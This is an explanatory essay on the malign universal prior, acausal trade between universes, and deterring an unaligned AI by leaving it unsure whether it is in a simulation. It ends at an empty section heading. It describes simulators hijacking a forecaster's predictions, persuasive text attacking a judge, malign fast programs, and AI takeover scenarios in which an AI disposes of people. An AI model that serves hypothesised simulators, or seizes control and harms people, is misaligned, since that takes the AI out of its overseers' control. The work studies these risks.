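$$\text{a copy: } K(\text{laws})+K(\text{their start})+K(\text{the copy's location})$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest description, given the parts already described. In Wei Dai's example, a civilisation builds full-scale physical copies of our planet, with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events. Known physics shortens the first term in both lines equally, so the ordering doesn't help distinguish the planet from a copy.

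A trillion copies might have up to a trillion times the weight of one, an advantage of about 40 bits. The advantage holds if a program locates each copy by its coordinates, which take about as many bits however many copies there are. If the program instead finds the simulators' headquarters and then picks a copy by number, writing a number up to a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage. Wyeth thinks the simulators don't get the full factor of a trillion.

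A physics-based ordering can even help these agents. According to Xu, a good strategy for an attacker is to look for forecasters whose version of the prior gives the attacker's own world a short description. If agents in a world with our physics know that a forecaster favours such worlds, they know that theirs will be among the first it examines. They can also get hints about the output channel from the machine's built-in commands. For instance, if the machine has a short command for measuring the density of matter at a point, they could arrange matter to suit that command.

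One possible defence is to make the prior hard to predict. Xu suggests choosing the universal computer using very precise historical data, so that agents would have to simulate our history in detail to find out which one we use. A physics-based ordering makes the prior easy to predict, because anyone who knows our physics can guess the ordering.

### Ruling out other worlds

Allowing only programs that follow known physics would exclude the Game of Life agents as direct explanations of the data, although a universe with our physics could still contain a computer that runs the Game of Life. But it would also exclude the hypothesis that our world is a simulation run from a universe with different laws, and that hypothesis might be true.

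If a physics-based ordering gave zero probability to the hypothesis that our world is a simulation, no evidence could convince the forecaster otherwise, since a probability that starts at zero stays there. If the simulators rearranged the stars to spell out a message, the forecaster would treat it as an extraordinary coincidence and expect the next message to be just as unlikely. Under a mixed ordering that reserves 1/1,024 of the probability for enumerating every computation, 10 bits of evidence would make up for the penalty.

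One proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, puts the restriction in an agent's goal rather than its beliefs. An agent meant to promote human flourishing would aim for it only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics, lasts for trillions of years, and limits how fast information can travel. A simulation detailed enough to meet these conditions would be indistinguishable from the real world, and under the proposal, the people in it count as real too. If a voice boomed from every electron in the universe, the agent would treat it as an unlikely quantum fluke, because in any world where it was a miracle, nothing the agent did would count towards its goal.

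Since this might make the agent helpless in a world where miracles occur, the proposal also has a graded version. It multiplies the value of each outcome by a number $r$, which is close to 1 for realistic worlds and much lower for miraculous or obviously simulated ones. If an agent is 90 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and $r$ is 0.01 there, the simulation gets a decision weight of $0.9\times0.01=0.009$, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary world. The agent then acts as if the chance of being in a simulation were about 8 per cent. As long as the agent can't influence $r$, multiplying by it has the same effect on the agent's choices as changing the prior.

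According to the proposal, every solution has drawbacks. If we are in a simulation, an agent made to ignore simulations will neglect whatever the simulators might do to us. The proposal also fails to catch Wei Dai's nanobots, which follow the known laws of physics and so don't look like a miracle. The same issue arises in the later problem of bargains with simulated AIs, since an AI that ignores simulations also ignores offers from simulators.

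### General programs that come back through the judge

Christiano pointed out that a restricted search can also fail when it looks for explanations instead of programs. An explanation might be a description in ordinary language of how two models of physics correspond. Searching for explanations seems safer because a paragraph of text doesn't run anything.

However, someone has to read each candidate paragraph and judge how well it explains the data. With enough candidates, some will be attacks on the reader. They might persuade the reader to carry out an arbitrary computation by claiming that its result explains the data. If Xu's estimate of about 16 bytes is right, a complete world of agents could be specified in a single line, leaving the rest of the page for persuasion. The search would then include the general programs it was supposed to exclude, because the reader would be running them.

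Christiano saw two ways to deal with this. One is to make the judge immune to such attacks, which he thought was quite hard. The other is to ensure the search can always do directly whatever an attacker would persuade the judge to do, so that the attack offers no advantage. But this basically means putting all the general programs back into the search.

A physics-based ordering has this weakness if a person decides which candidates resemble known physics. A strict file format avoids it by excluding anything that needs interpretation, but this would also exclude a correct theory that is unfamiliar.

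### Removing the location program

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thinks the problem has little to do with the oddities of the universal prior. She illustrates the problem with a fable in which wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, but can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a wizard or a milkmaid. It eventually concludes that people in simpler universes like to simulate its point of view, and starts to serve them instead of the wizards.

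According to Kosoy, the being makes this mistake because it prefers simple explanations, can reason well enough to work out what simulators are like, and is *Cartesian*, meaning that its hypotheses must directly predict its own observations. A Cartesian hypothesis needs a *bridge rule*, which connects the state of the universe to what the agent observes. A location program makes this connection. Malign hypotheses do well because they can specify the bridge rule with little added complexity, since simulators are interested only in agents that matter.

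Kosoy's alternative is *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions over what might happen, rather than the single distribution of an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, and the agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case within the set. This lets the agent use hypotheses that describe only part of a world too complex for it to simulate. In the physicalist version, hypotheses describe the universe and which computations take place in it, including the agent's own. They don't have to predict a particular stream of observations, so they don't need a bridge rule.

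In the bit comparison, this removes most of $S$, because there is no longer a long location program on which the agents can save bits. It still takes bits to specify their world, their signal and their decision to try. Malign hypotheses don't disappear, but Kosoy argues that they lose their astronomical advantage. An AI could then use a *confidence threshold*, acting only when the action is safe under every hypothesis with a substantial share of the weight.

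Christiano doubted that this would be enough. If malign hypotheses have 99.9999999 per cent of the weight, a threshold works only if it includes hypotheses with a billionth of the weight. The correct hypothesis therefore has to be within about 30 bits of the malign ones. He thought attackers would keep some of their advantage by concentrating on the users who matter most. Kosoy replied by asking what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one couldn't. She suspects that two physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree about that universe, which would let an AI and its user reach the same conclusions, but she hasn't proved this.

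The fable also introduces *metacosmology*, the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what their civilisations are like. It is an alternative to running every program. Nobody could simulate another universe in detail, but a powerful reasoner might be able to estimate general facts about all these universes, such as how often civilisations simulate worlds like ours and what those civilisations want.

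We could use metacosmology to estimate how common the attackers are, and so check whether the attack is a serious threat. But metacosmology could also make the attack possible without any simulation, because an AI that infers what the simulators want may act on it even if it has never run their program. Kosoy therefore thinks penalising slow programs wouldn't be a robust defence.

Kosoy accepts that such reasoning can be correct. If metacosmology explained the exact value of a physical constant as the one that simulators prefer, and no other theory could explain it, it would be reasonable to take the simulators seriously. One commenter would rather train an AI to avoid this kind of reasoning, and to stop and ask for help when its motives conflict. Kosoy replies that an AI that stops for every small conflict would never do anything, while one that tolerates some conflict would let the malign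 hypotheses win.

### An honest program with the same shortcut

The agents gain their advantage by looking only at data that feed important decisions. A program without any agents could include the same rule and then predict honestly. The critic who doubted that agents could find their output channel compared the two options in bits:

| Step | Agents | Honest program |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life evolves | 18 | – |
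| The machine has not started printing | 18 | – |
| The agents guess a channel they can control | 40 | – |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | – |
| They decide to mislead | 5 | – |
| The rule is written into the program | – | 30 |
| Total | 96 | 30 |

Both options then need the same number of bits to pick out our data. On these figures, the honest program has $2^{66}$ times as much weight. The critic later reduced the estimate for guessing a channel to 25 bits, which still leaves a gap of 51 bits.

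Christiano thought that one of the main penalties counted against the agents, 20 bits for the two decisions together, was too high. It implies that only one civilisation in a million would attempt the attack, which he found surprisingly low, though "not totally indefensible". He also argued that an honest program has to define an important prediction, which is probably harder than defining some pattern that agents could build, as a program that relies on them must do. The critic guessed that this difference was 8 to 15 bits.

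The possibility of an honest competitor of this kind is a better objection than the claim that agents can't find their output, because it applies however large $S$ is. But the figures are rough guesses. The critic said that after an hour's thought, the estimate for the honest program might be anywhere from 18 to 100 bits, and 100 would put the agents ahead.

### Many correct predictions and one mistake

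If a program with $\ell$ bits describes the true source of the data, the universal prior gives the data at least $2^{-\ell}$ times the probability that the true source does. Over an unlimited stream of data, the forecaster therefore loses at most $\ell$ bits of accuracy compared with someone who knew the source from the start. Each time the agents make the forecaster give the actual outcome a thousandth of the probability that the true source gives it, they use up about 10 of those bits. With $\ell=21{,}111$, they can do this at most about 2,100 times.

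One reviewer of Xu's essay concluded that enough training data must eventually remove the agents' influence. This conclusion assumes that the data come from a computable source. It can fail if the forecasts affect what happens next, because the source then includes the forecaster, and the universal prior it uses isn't computable. The reviewer expected the problem to disappear once researchers understood how to reason about a world that contains the reasoner.

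Christiano replied that the agents could predict correctly except when a decision is important and nobody can learn of the mistake in time. One error might be enough, and the guarantee allows thousands. He agreed that the problem wouldn't matter if the forecaster got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover.

The same disagreement came up in 2025, in the comments on Wyeth's post. One commenter suggested considering only programs up to a fixed length and running time, which makes the forecaster computable and keeps a similar guarantee. Another replied that agents who predict well nearly all the time would stay far below the error limit and could choose when to make their mistakes, and offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of why the guarantee would rule this out.

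### Agents who cannot compute the prior

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a different difficulty. The agents live inside a program, so they can do only what is computable. The universal prior isn't computable, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can study people who use some practical approximation.

A practical approximation to the universal prior would favour fast programs, as Schmidhuber's Speed Prior does, because its users can't wait for a program to simulate billions of years of irrelevant galaxies before it prints anything. The program that simulates the agents' world is that slow. According to nostalgebraist, the agents can therefore influence the universal prior, whose users they can't understand, but not the users of fast approximations, whom they can understand.

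If the forecaster's method runs the agents' program, agents who simulate the forecaster must also simulate themselves, which makes their task even harder. Each nested simulation runs more slowly than the one containing it. By the time the agents' simulation reaches the moment when the forecaster reads their output, that moment may be far in the agents' past.

A commenter replied that you can influence a decision without being able to simulate the whole process. If a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess how officials will decide whom to trust and where the other experts are weak, without building a copy of the government. Similarly, the agents could make a good guess about a forecaster, and theorists often get useful results by assuming that such a guess is nearly perfect.

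In this case, nostalgebraist thinks that assumption may be unsafe. A small error in the agents' approximation might have a large effect, since the prior contains agents who are reasoning about the prior. Similarly, when air flows around a wing, even a tiny amount of friction creates a thin layer that behaves quite differently from the rest of the air, so a theory that ignores friction gets important facts wrong. The commenter expected rough models to be good enough at the deeper levels. Another reader said that "the hypothetical is confused", because the answer depends on how anyone could have access to an uncomputable prior in the first place.

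The point about speed is convincing for direct simulation. If the agents' world needs $2^{100}$ times as many steps as an honest program, dividing each program's weight by its running time puts them at a 100-bit disadvantage. Xu mentions an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that fast programs could still be malign. A program may save time by using a quick search to find a method for the task, and the quickest search won't always find the fastest method. The method it finds might have enough extra time to pursue its own aims.

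Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, avoids the question of computability. He argues that the universal prior isn't essential and that a more general argument can replace it. This makes the worry harder to dismiss on technical grounds, but the argument no longer has the exact weights that made the bit comparison possible. Christiano raises a related concern about ordinary machine learning in *Better priors as a safety problem*, where he argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses the wrong prior and that this is probably a safety problem.

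### What the attackers would need

Wyeth used to reject the argument because a good reasoner who might be in a simulation should take that possibility seriously, and doing so doesn't mean the reasoner is being attacked. He partly changed his mind after conversations at a conference. The universal prior gives no special weight to the possibility that a computer within the world is doing the predicting, so a forecaster who uses it would be surprised to be inside a robot rather than a cloud of dust. Simulators could exploit this surprise. He compares the result to "I think, therefore God exists," in the sense that my being a thinking being is so unlikely that another thinking being must have arranged it.

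But he thinks the attackers face many obstacles. Their universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify. They have to care a great deal about other universes and have a lot of computing power to spare. Our universe also has to be computable, and preferably simple.

They may also have to coordinate with attackers who want different things, because otherwise their efforts might cancel out. Xu suggests that a hundred equally powerful civilisations could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, so that each gets a hundredth of the influence on average. Each would lose only 7 bits this way.

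Interference also becomes harder over time, because only a few moments in history have short descriptions and such moments become rarer. Wyeth expects a forecaster to learn eventually that nobody is interfering, though this could take many years. Wei Dai had argued earlier that simulators could keep their total weight from falling by abandoning each simulation some time after interfering and starting a new one from an untouched copy.

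The dispute is unresolved. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of posts last edited in February 2026, includes both attacks on the argument and defences of it. The two sides agree more about practice than theory. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and Christiano also considers the problem unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. He thinks a forecaster is already using its computing power poorly if its hypotheses contain agents much smarter than itself.

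## Choosing which other worlds to simulate for acausal trade

*Acausal trade* is cooperation between agents who cannot interact but who each act on a prediction of what the other does. The agents might live in separate universes, for example. An agent who wants to trade has to work out who else might exist and what they want. One way is to run the programs of other worlds and see who lives in them. Any world with a suitable partner will do, and known physics is much less obviously a good guide to such worlds than to our own.

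### A trade without contact

*Acausal trade*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, describes two agents, one that mainly needs time and one that mainly needs space. Suppose each ends up in a universe rich in the resource the other needs. Each can use its universe for its own aims and gain 1 unit, or use it for the other's aims, in which case the other gains 10 units.

| | Space agent keeps its universe | Space agent helps |
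|---|---|---|
| Time agent keeps its universe | 1 each | time agent 11, space agent 0 |
| Time agent helps | time agent 0, space agent 11 | 10 each |

Whatever the space agent does, the time agent gets 1 unit more by keeping its universe for itself. If both reason this way, each gets 1 unit instead of 10. But if the space agent helps only when it predicts that the time agent will help, the time agent will probably lose that help by keeping its universe.

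Let $w$ be the probability that such a partner exists, $p$ the probability that it predicts correctly, $b$ the benefit of its help and $h$ the cost of helping it. Helping yields $wpb$ on average, while keeping yields $h+w(1-p)b$. So helping is better if

$$w(2p-1)\,b>h$$

In the example, $b=10$ and $h=1$. If the partner certainly exists, its predictions need to be right more than 55 per cent of the time. If the chance that it exists is one in five, they need to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in ten, even perfect prediction only breaks even.

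An acausal trade needs a partner who is likely enough to exist, predictions that are better than chance, and help that benefits the recipient much more than it burdens the giver. These conditions have to hold for both sides, so a very weak agent may have nothing to offer a strong one. Backing out at the last moment doesn't work, because a good predictor would have expected it.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to reason this way. In Newcomb's problem, you can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects you to leave the open one. Your choice can't change the closed box's contents. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, cites a survey in which about 30 per cent of professional philosophers would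 take both boxes and 20 per cent only the closed one. Someone who would take both boxes has little reason to trade acausally.

### Why other universes might be good partners

*The Hour I First Believed* (Alexander, 2018), a half-joking essay, imagines superintelligences that each control a universe and work out what other universes contain. They start with the simplest ones, because Alexander supposes that simpler universes exist "more". In his example, one superintelligence wants to protect sentient beings and another wants paperclips. The one that wants paperclips spares a small civilisation in its universe, and in return the other turns an uninhabited star into paperclips.

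*Universes can specialize*, a forum post, argues that the largest gains from trade come from differences between universes. Suppose we want widgets and the other side wants diamonds. In our universe a galaxy can become 10 widgets or 1,000 diamonds, and in theirs 1,000 widgets or 10 diamonds. If each side makes what the other wants, each gets 1,000 per galaxy instead of 10. If their universe had the same physics as ours, they could make only 10 widgets per galaxy for us, and we would gain nothing.

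Acausal trade appeals only to agents who care about what exists in other universes, because the goods never leave the universe where they are made. One reader of the post could not see how anyone benefits from goods that can't be sent to them, but people care about the suffering of strangers they will never meet, and some care about people who died long ago.

Competition may also reduce the gains from trade. If a distant agent badly wants a particular pattern in our universe, anyone here who trades acausally could supply it, so the return they receive would fall towards the value of the resources needed to make it.

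### Gurkenglas's hundred universes

A LessWrong user saw the point of acausal trade between different versions of our own world, but asked for a concrete example involving worlds with different laws of physics. The user illustrated trade between versions of our own world with a card game. Alice draws a king or an ace and may show it or hide it. Bob guesses the probability $p$ that it is an ace, and Alice gets $100(1-p^2)$ points. If she shows only kings, she gets 100 points with a king and 0 with an ace, because Bob can infer that a hidden card is an ace. If she always hides the card, Bob guesses one half and she gets 75 points with either card. By hiding a king, Alice gives up 25 points so that the version of her with an ace, who doesn't exist, would have gained 75.

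The one answer, from a user called Gurkenglas, supposes a 20 per cent chance that 100 deterministic universes make up 20 per cent of the multiverse. In each of them:

- life can evolve
- a planet-sized computer in our universe can simulate the early history
- the inhabitants can build a hypercomputer, a machine that goes beyond what any ordinary computer can do.

With a hypercomputer, the aliens can see what everyone in the multiverse does. We can't simulate the hypercomputer, but we can simulate the aliens until they build it and then try to prove what they will do with it. They might put a deliberately simple AI in charge to make this proof easy. In Gurkenglas's example, one species loves diplomatic rituals and wants other universes to contain an ambassador of its kind. We build an embassy, and the aliens use their hypercomputer to create infinitely many happy humans. If this would satisfy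 20 per cent of what the searcher cares about, the expected gain is

$$\frac{1}{100}\times0.2\times0.2\times0.2=0.00008$$

or 0.008 per cent of everything the searcher cares about. Capping the value of infinitely many humans at 20 per cent is important, because otherwise any chance at all of such a trade would outweigh everything else.

The computer seems to use only a tiny share of our universe compared with the expected gain. An Earth-sized planet has about $10^{-28}$ of the mass of all the stars in Hutter's count, so the expected gain is around $10^{24}$ times that share.

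However, the result depends almost entirely on the assumed weights. Each of the hundred universes is given 0.2 per cent of the multiverse, the weight of a 9-bit program. Xu's favourable estimate for a Game of Life world with intelligent agents was 112 bits. If each universe has the weight of a 112-bit program and the other numbers stay the same, the expected gain falls below $10^{-35}$, and the computer costs about ten million times the expected gain.

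This comparison counts our own universe at full value. A searcher who discounts every universe by the length of its program should discount ours too, by a factor of $2^{16{,}000}$ on Hutter's figure. The resources used for the computer would then have practically no value. But aliens who reasoned the same way would also care very little about an embassy here. They might still agree if they gave up nothing by creating the humans.

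The requirement that a planet-sized computer be enough is also demanding. Bostrom estimated that such a machine could do about $10^{42}$ operations per second, or $3\times10^{58}$ in a billion years. Updating every atom of the Earth once a second over the planet's history would take about $10^{67}$ operations. So life in the alien universe would have to evolve with hundreds of millions of times less computation than even this crude simulation of Earth.

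The user who asked the question still wanted to know what we could offer such aliens that they couldn't make themselves. An agent with a hypercomputer could simulate as many embassies as it liked. The trade makes sense only because this species cares where the embassy is. Oesterheld describes the opposite case, an imaginary species called the Namuhs whose bodies need slightly different laws of physics. They care only about real Namuhs, not simulated ones, so nobody in our universe can do anything for them. To trade with us, a partner with different physics must therefore want something that our physics allows and that it can't get at home. Such wants are possible, but there is no evidence about how common they are.

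### When a run is worth its cost

The calculation leads to a general rule. Simulate world $i$ if

$$w_i\,q_i\,g_i>c_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of the world, $q_i$ is the chance that the run reveals a partner who can predict us and would trade, $g_i$ is the gain from the trade after paying for our side of it, and $c_i$ is the cost of the run. The cost should include any harm to the beings inside the simulation. The gain includes only what the run adds, so if we would have made the same deal without it, the run is worth nothing.

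Suppose a familiar world has a weight of 1/100 and a one-in-ten chance of containing a trading partner. Trade would gain 1,000 units, and simulating the world would use 10. The expected gain is only 1 unit, so the simulation isn't worth running. If an alien world has a tenth of the weight and a tenth of the chance, but trade would gain a million units, the expected gain is 10 units, so a simulation that uses up to that much is worth running.

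If there isn't enough time for every worthwhile run, a searcher should start with the worlds that have the highest $w_iq_ig_i/c_i$. If the chance of a partner ($q_i$) and the gain ($g_i$) are the same for every world, this ranks worlds by weight divided by running time ($w_i/c_i$), which is the order in which Levin search finishes programs. Levin search is therefore a sensible default for someone who knows nothing about possible partners.

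Known physics is evidence about the target when we search for our own universe. In a search for trading partners, a world's similarity to our physics is an advantage only if it raises the world's weight, the chance that it contains a partner, or the gain from trade, or if it reduces the computation needed to simulate it.

Doubt that other kinds of universe exist probably raises the weight of worlds with our physics. We know that our laws hold in at least one place, and they may hold far beyond the region we can see. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" so broadly that a single infinite universe counts as one. He also cites informal polls in which 10 to 50 per cent of physicists accepted many-worlds, which, if true, would provide more partners with our physics.

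Partners in worlds like ours should also be easier to understand. We know that our physical laws can produce intelligent life, but nobody has shown that a small pattern in the Game of Life can. Exact simulations of worlds like ours may be out of reach, though, because simulating a quantum world on a classical computer takes a lot of computation, and our past may have used about as much computation as our universe allows.

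The gains from specialisation are smaller when the physics is the same, though different histories can still produce some. In one of Oesterheld's examples, you want only to reduce suffering, and your world has little left. You can either reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 unit, or create a flourishing society worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. One of those agents loves art and lives in a world full of art and misery, where she could relieve suffering with little sacrifice.

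Simple alien worlds get more weight if short programs count most, and perhaps also take less computation to simulate and offer more gain from trade. Their weakness is the low chance of finding a trading partner. One critic on LessWrong objects that there are more possible agents than "atom-femtoseconds" in the universe. Even if each of about $10^{80}$ atoms had tested a new world every femtosecond since the big bang, or for about $4\times10^{32}$ femtoseconds, the search would have covered only programs of up to about 375 bits.

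Another commenter replied that we don't need to search all possible agents, only those that would make good partners. For example, an agent might ideally want a specific arrangement of molecules but accept a lot of granite spheres. We could satisfy many such agents without knowing exactly what each one wants. This makes the search easier, but we would still need a way to recognise those agents without running their worlds.

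### Would aliens look for us?

Acausal trade requires us to predict an alien and the alien to predict us. If there are a thousand equally promising worlds and each searcher can simulate ten, two particular searchers have a one in 10,000 chance of choosing each other's worlds. They would do much better if they could independently arrive at the same short list.

In game theory, a *focal point*, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Oesterheld adapts a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people may each send a telegram to a trillionaire. If exactly five do, those five get a billion dollars each, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Without further information, the best they can do is each send a telegram with a probability of one quarter, which succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. If they are also numbered 1 to 20, everyone can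 guess that numbers 1 to 5 should send one. Oesterheld points out that agents in different universes have no shared conventions, such as driving on the right, to help them.

Anyone could think of the rule "start with worlds like your own", but searchers with different physics would use it to pick different worlds. It makes our physics a focal point only for agents who already share it. Some forum participants would therefore start with other branches of our recent history and try to reach more alien partners later.

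If everyone starts with the shortest programs, their lists will be more similar but not identical, because program lengths depend on the language. Our universe would come much too late on any of these lists. Even at Hutter's 16,000 bits, its program is far longer than the 375 bits that the imaginary search using every atom could reach. So we might find aliens in a simple world who have no hope of finding us by enumeration. Gurkenglas's aliens avoid this problem because they have a hypercomputer, which would also make them good at steering the universal prior.

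Our physics might still stand out if it were unusually useful for some purpose. Gurkenglas suggests, not entirely seriously, that some agents might care most about universes with our laws because large quantum computers make exponentially many timelines interact. That interaction wouldn't require our particle masses. The basic rules of quantum theory are much shorter than a complete program for our universe, so aliens might be able to think about quantum worlds in general without ever finding ours.

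### Proofs in place of simulations

Simulation leads to an infinite regress when each agent's choice depends on the other's. To predict you, I have to simulate you simulating me, and so on.

Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that acausal trade fails whether or not the simulations are perfect. Heinen reasons that a perfect simulation would be a real universe, and that its host couldn't learn anything from it because Alexander assumes real universes can't communicate. This seems mistaken, because the host would be reading its own computer, not receiving a message from the distant universe. Heinen's better objection is that small errors in an imperfect simulation grow over time, and nobody can check the simulation against the original. Gurkenglas's deterministic universes avoid these errors if the computer can calculate them exactly. Rough predictions may also be enough, since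 55 per cent accuracy was sufficient in the first example.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks that agents should mostly reason about each other instead of simulating each other, because a proof can refer to itself without an endless regress. He recommends a result called Payor's lemma. Let $x$ mean "both agents cooperate" and $\Box x$ mean "there is a proof of $x$". Each agent cooperates if it can prove that a proof of $x$ would make $x$ true. The proof that both cooperate takes six lines:

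1. $x\to(\Box x\to x)$, by ordinary logic.
2. $\Box x\to\Box(\Box x\to x)$, because anyone with a proof of $x$ can use line 1 to extend it.
3. $\Box(\Box x\to x)\to x$, because both agents follow the rule.
4. $\Box x\to x$, from lines 2 and 3.
5. $\Box(\Box x\to x)$, because lines 1 to 4 are a proof of line 4.
6. $x$, from lines 3 and 5.

Neither agent has to run the other, which removes most of $c_i$ once they know each other's rules. But line 3 assumes they already know them. To learn that a particular alien follows the rule, we might still have to find its world and study it.

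Critch suggests avoiding much of this by working out what a wide range of civilisations would agree on, rather than looking for particular partners, so that many of them reward us at once. He expects them to agree on norms more than on individual trades, especially norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting another civilisation's consent before entering its territory. He thinks moral philosophers have been doing roughly this kind of reasoning for a long time.

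Wei Dai asked why civilisations would agree on norms instead of merging all their values into a single goal. He added that many of the agents might be AIs that their creators had failed to control, whose preferences would be harder to guess. Critch replied that merging is risky because an agent could exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share, so the agents would need norms about when and how to merge. This answer is reasonable, but Critch only sketches the case for his particular norms. His approach greatly reduces the computation needed for the search, but gives up the large gains that depend on knowing exactly what a partner wants.

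### Cooperation between similar minds

Oesterheld's alternative needs neither simulations nor proofs. He starts from another of Hofstadter's games, in which twenty people who think alike each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other players $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates but only $5 if everyone defects.

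Defecting always pays $5 more if the other players' choices are fixed. But if the players think alike, your own choice is evidence about theirs. If each of the others is $d$ more likely to cooperate given that you do, you can expect an extra $38d$ dollars from cooperating, which is more than $5 if $d$ is above about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation *superrationality*, and Oesterheld applies it to agents throughout the multiverse. If we help other value systems when we give up little by doing so, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere help ours.

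Simulating the other worlds before choosing whether to cooperate could prevent cooperation. In Oesterheld's version of the game with a devious postal worker, each player learns before choosing that 18 of the 19 others will defect. Their own choice then gives them almost no further evidence about what the others will do, so they defect, and the prediction comes true. They would defect for the same reason if they learned that everyone else was cooperating. Oesterheld's remedy is to commit to cooperating before finding out what the others will do. A searcher who hasn't made this commitment might do worse by simulating a partner's world than by not simulating it.

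The agents we help don't have to be the ones who help us. In another game, the players stand in a long line without knowing their positions, and each can give up $2 to give the next player $5. Nobody can repay the player who gave to them, but similar players do better if they all give. Similarly, we could help agents who will never find our world, in the hope that other agents, whom we will never find, will help us.

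We would still need some idea of what these agents want. Oesterheld would infer their values from how biological and cultural evolution work, and thinks a rough picture would be enough. This depends on the agents having evolved somewhat as we did, so it works better for worlds that resemble ours in this respect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists later research, up to 2025, on evidential cooperation in large worlds, as the idea is now called, but says it isn't currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

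### Whether the other worlds exist or matter

Several LessWrong critics reject acausal trade because there may be nobody to trade with. One finds it odd to satisfy the preferences of something nonexistent in return for a nonexistent reward. Alexander relies on Tegmark's theory that every mathematical structure exists. Heinen objects that the theory would make consciousness mathematical too, and nobody understands consciousness well enough to know whether it is.

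Defenders of acausal trade reply that a trade doesn't require certainty, because a low probability only reduces the weight. This reply is stronger for distant regions of our own universe than for worlds with other physics. We have some astronomical evidence about the size of our universe, but we have no observational evidence about how to divide weight among all possible programs. In Gurkenglas's example, changing the weight from 9 bits to 112 turned an excellent trade into a bad one, and we couldn't determine by measurement which figure is closer to correct.

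A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* points out that everyday examples are convincing partly because someone can check later. If you expect a descendant of the other party to check whether you kept your side of the deal, you have an ordinary reason to keep it. In a trade between universes, neither side can check, so a searcher who modelled a partner wrongly, or imagined one that doesn't exist, would keep honouring the trade and never discover the mistake.

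## Persuading an AI that it may be in a simulation

A civilisation that wants an acausal trade could also build its partners' worlds itself. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes this as protection against an AI that takes over a planet and has no use for the people on it. If another civilisation simulates such takeovers and rewards the AIs that spare people, an AI that can't tell whether its own world is real has a reason to spare people too.

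Rolf Nelson suggested a version of the idea on a message board in 2007, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* briefly discusses it under the name "anthropic capture".

### The bargain

The plan has five steps:

1. A civilisation builds a superintelligent AI that shares its goals, and spreads through a large part of the universe.
2. It simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI, in enough detail to fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over a world.
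3. In some of these simulations, an AI takes over.
4. Suppose the AI prevents other dangerous AIs, leaves the people unharmed, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The civilisation then reveals itself and gives the AI ten real planets.
5. If the AI harms the people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, the civilisation stops it and gives it at most a server to run on.

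An AI in the real world loses one planet by cooperating and can still take the rest of the universe, while an AI in a simulation gains ten planets. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should cooperate when $10q>1-q$, where $q$ is the chance that it is in such a simulation. This is true when $q$ is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The AI has to rewrite its code while it is still unsure whether its world is real. If it later becomes confident that it isn't in a simulation, it will already have bound itself.

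An AI that spares people probably gives up more than one planet, because it can't turn the whole Earth into a launch site and so starts its expansion later. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi, who allows for rival aliens, estimates the loss at no more than one part in 100 million per year. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, added that someone might build a competing AI during the delay.

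The reward is also a real loss to the civilisation that gives it. Matolcsi accepts that someone who only wants as many good lives as possible should refuse to give up ten planets here to save one elsewhere. He would give them up because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

### Choosing worlds that look real

The simulators don't know what has happened in the worlds they want to protect, so they have to draw possible histories from some distribution. Enumerating every program would be useless because, on Hutter's figure of 16,000 bits for the known laws, only about one run in $2^{16{,}000}$ would follow our physics. An AI that observed our physics would then be almost certain that its world was real. If the simulators want to protect only worlds with the same laws as their own, they can restrict the search to known physics without losing anything.

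Known laws are not enough, though. Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated the problem with a gas that starts compressed into one corner of a box and spreads until it fills the box. You can easily invent an arrangement of molecules with the right temperature and pressure. But if you ran it backwards, the molecules would almost certainly not return to the corner the way the real ones would. In the same way, a convincing imitation of the Earth in the 2020s is unlikely to be a state that physics would produce from the big bang.

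Soares turned this into an objection based on entropy, the average number of bits needed to single out one outcome of a distribution. If the simulators choose evenly among $2^N$ worlds, the distribution has $N$ bits of entropy, and each simulation has a $2^{-N}$ chance of being any particular world. Soares therefore multiplied the probability of being in a simulation by $2^{-N}$. If $N$ is 1,000, the simulators would need about $10^{301}$ simulations to offset that factor, and they couldn't reward so many AIs.

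Matolcsi replied that the real history was just as improbable beforehand. Suppose half of all civilisations keep control of their AI, and each of those runs two simulations of a takeover. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should think it has a two in three chance of being in a simulation. It then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared and that its makers have two eyes. These details are improbable, but equally so in a real world and in a simulation, so the chance stays at two in three.

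### The odds for one observed world

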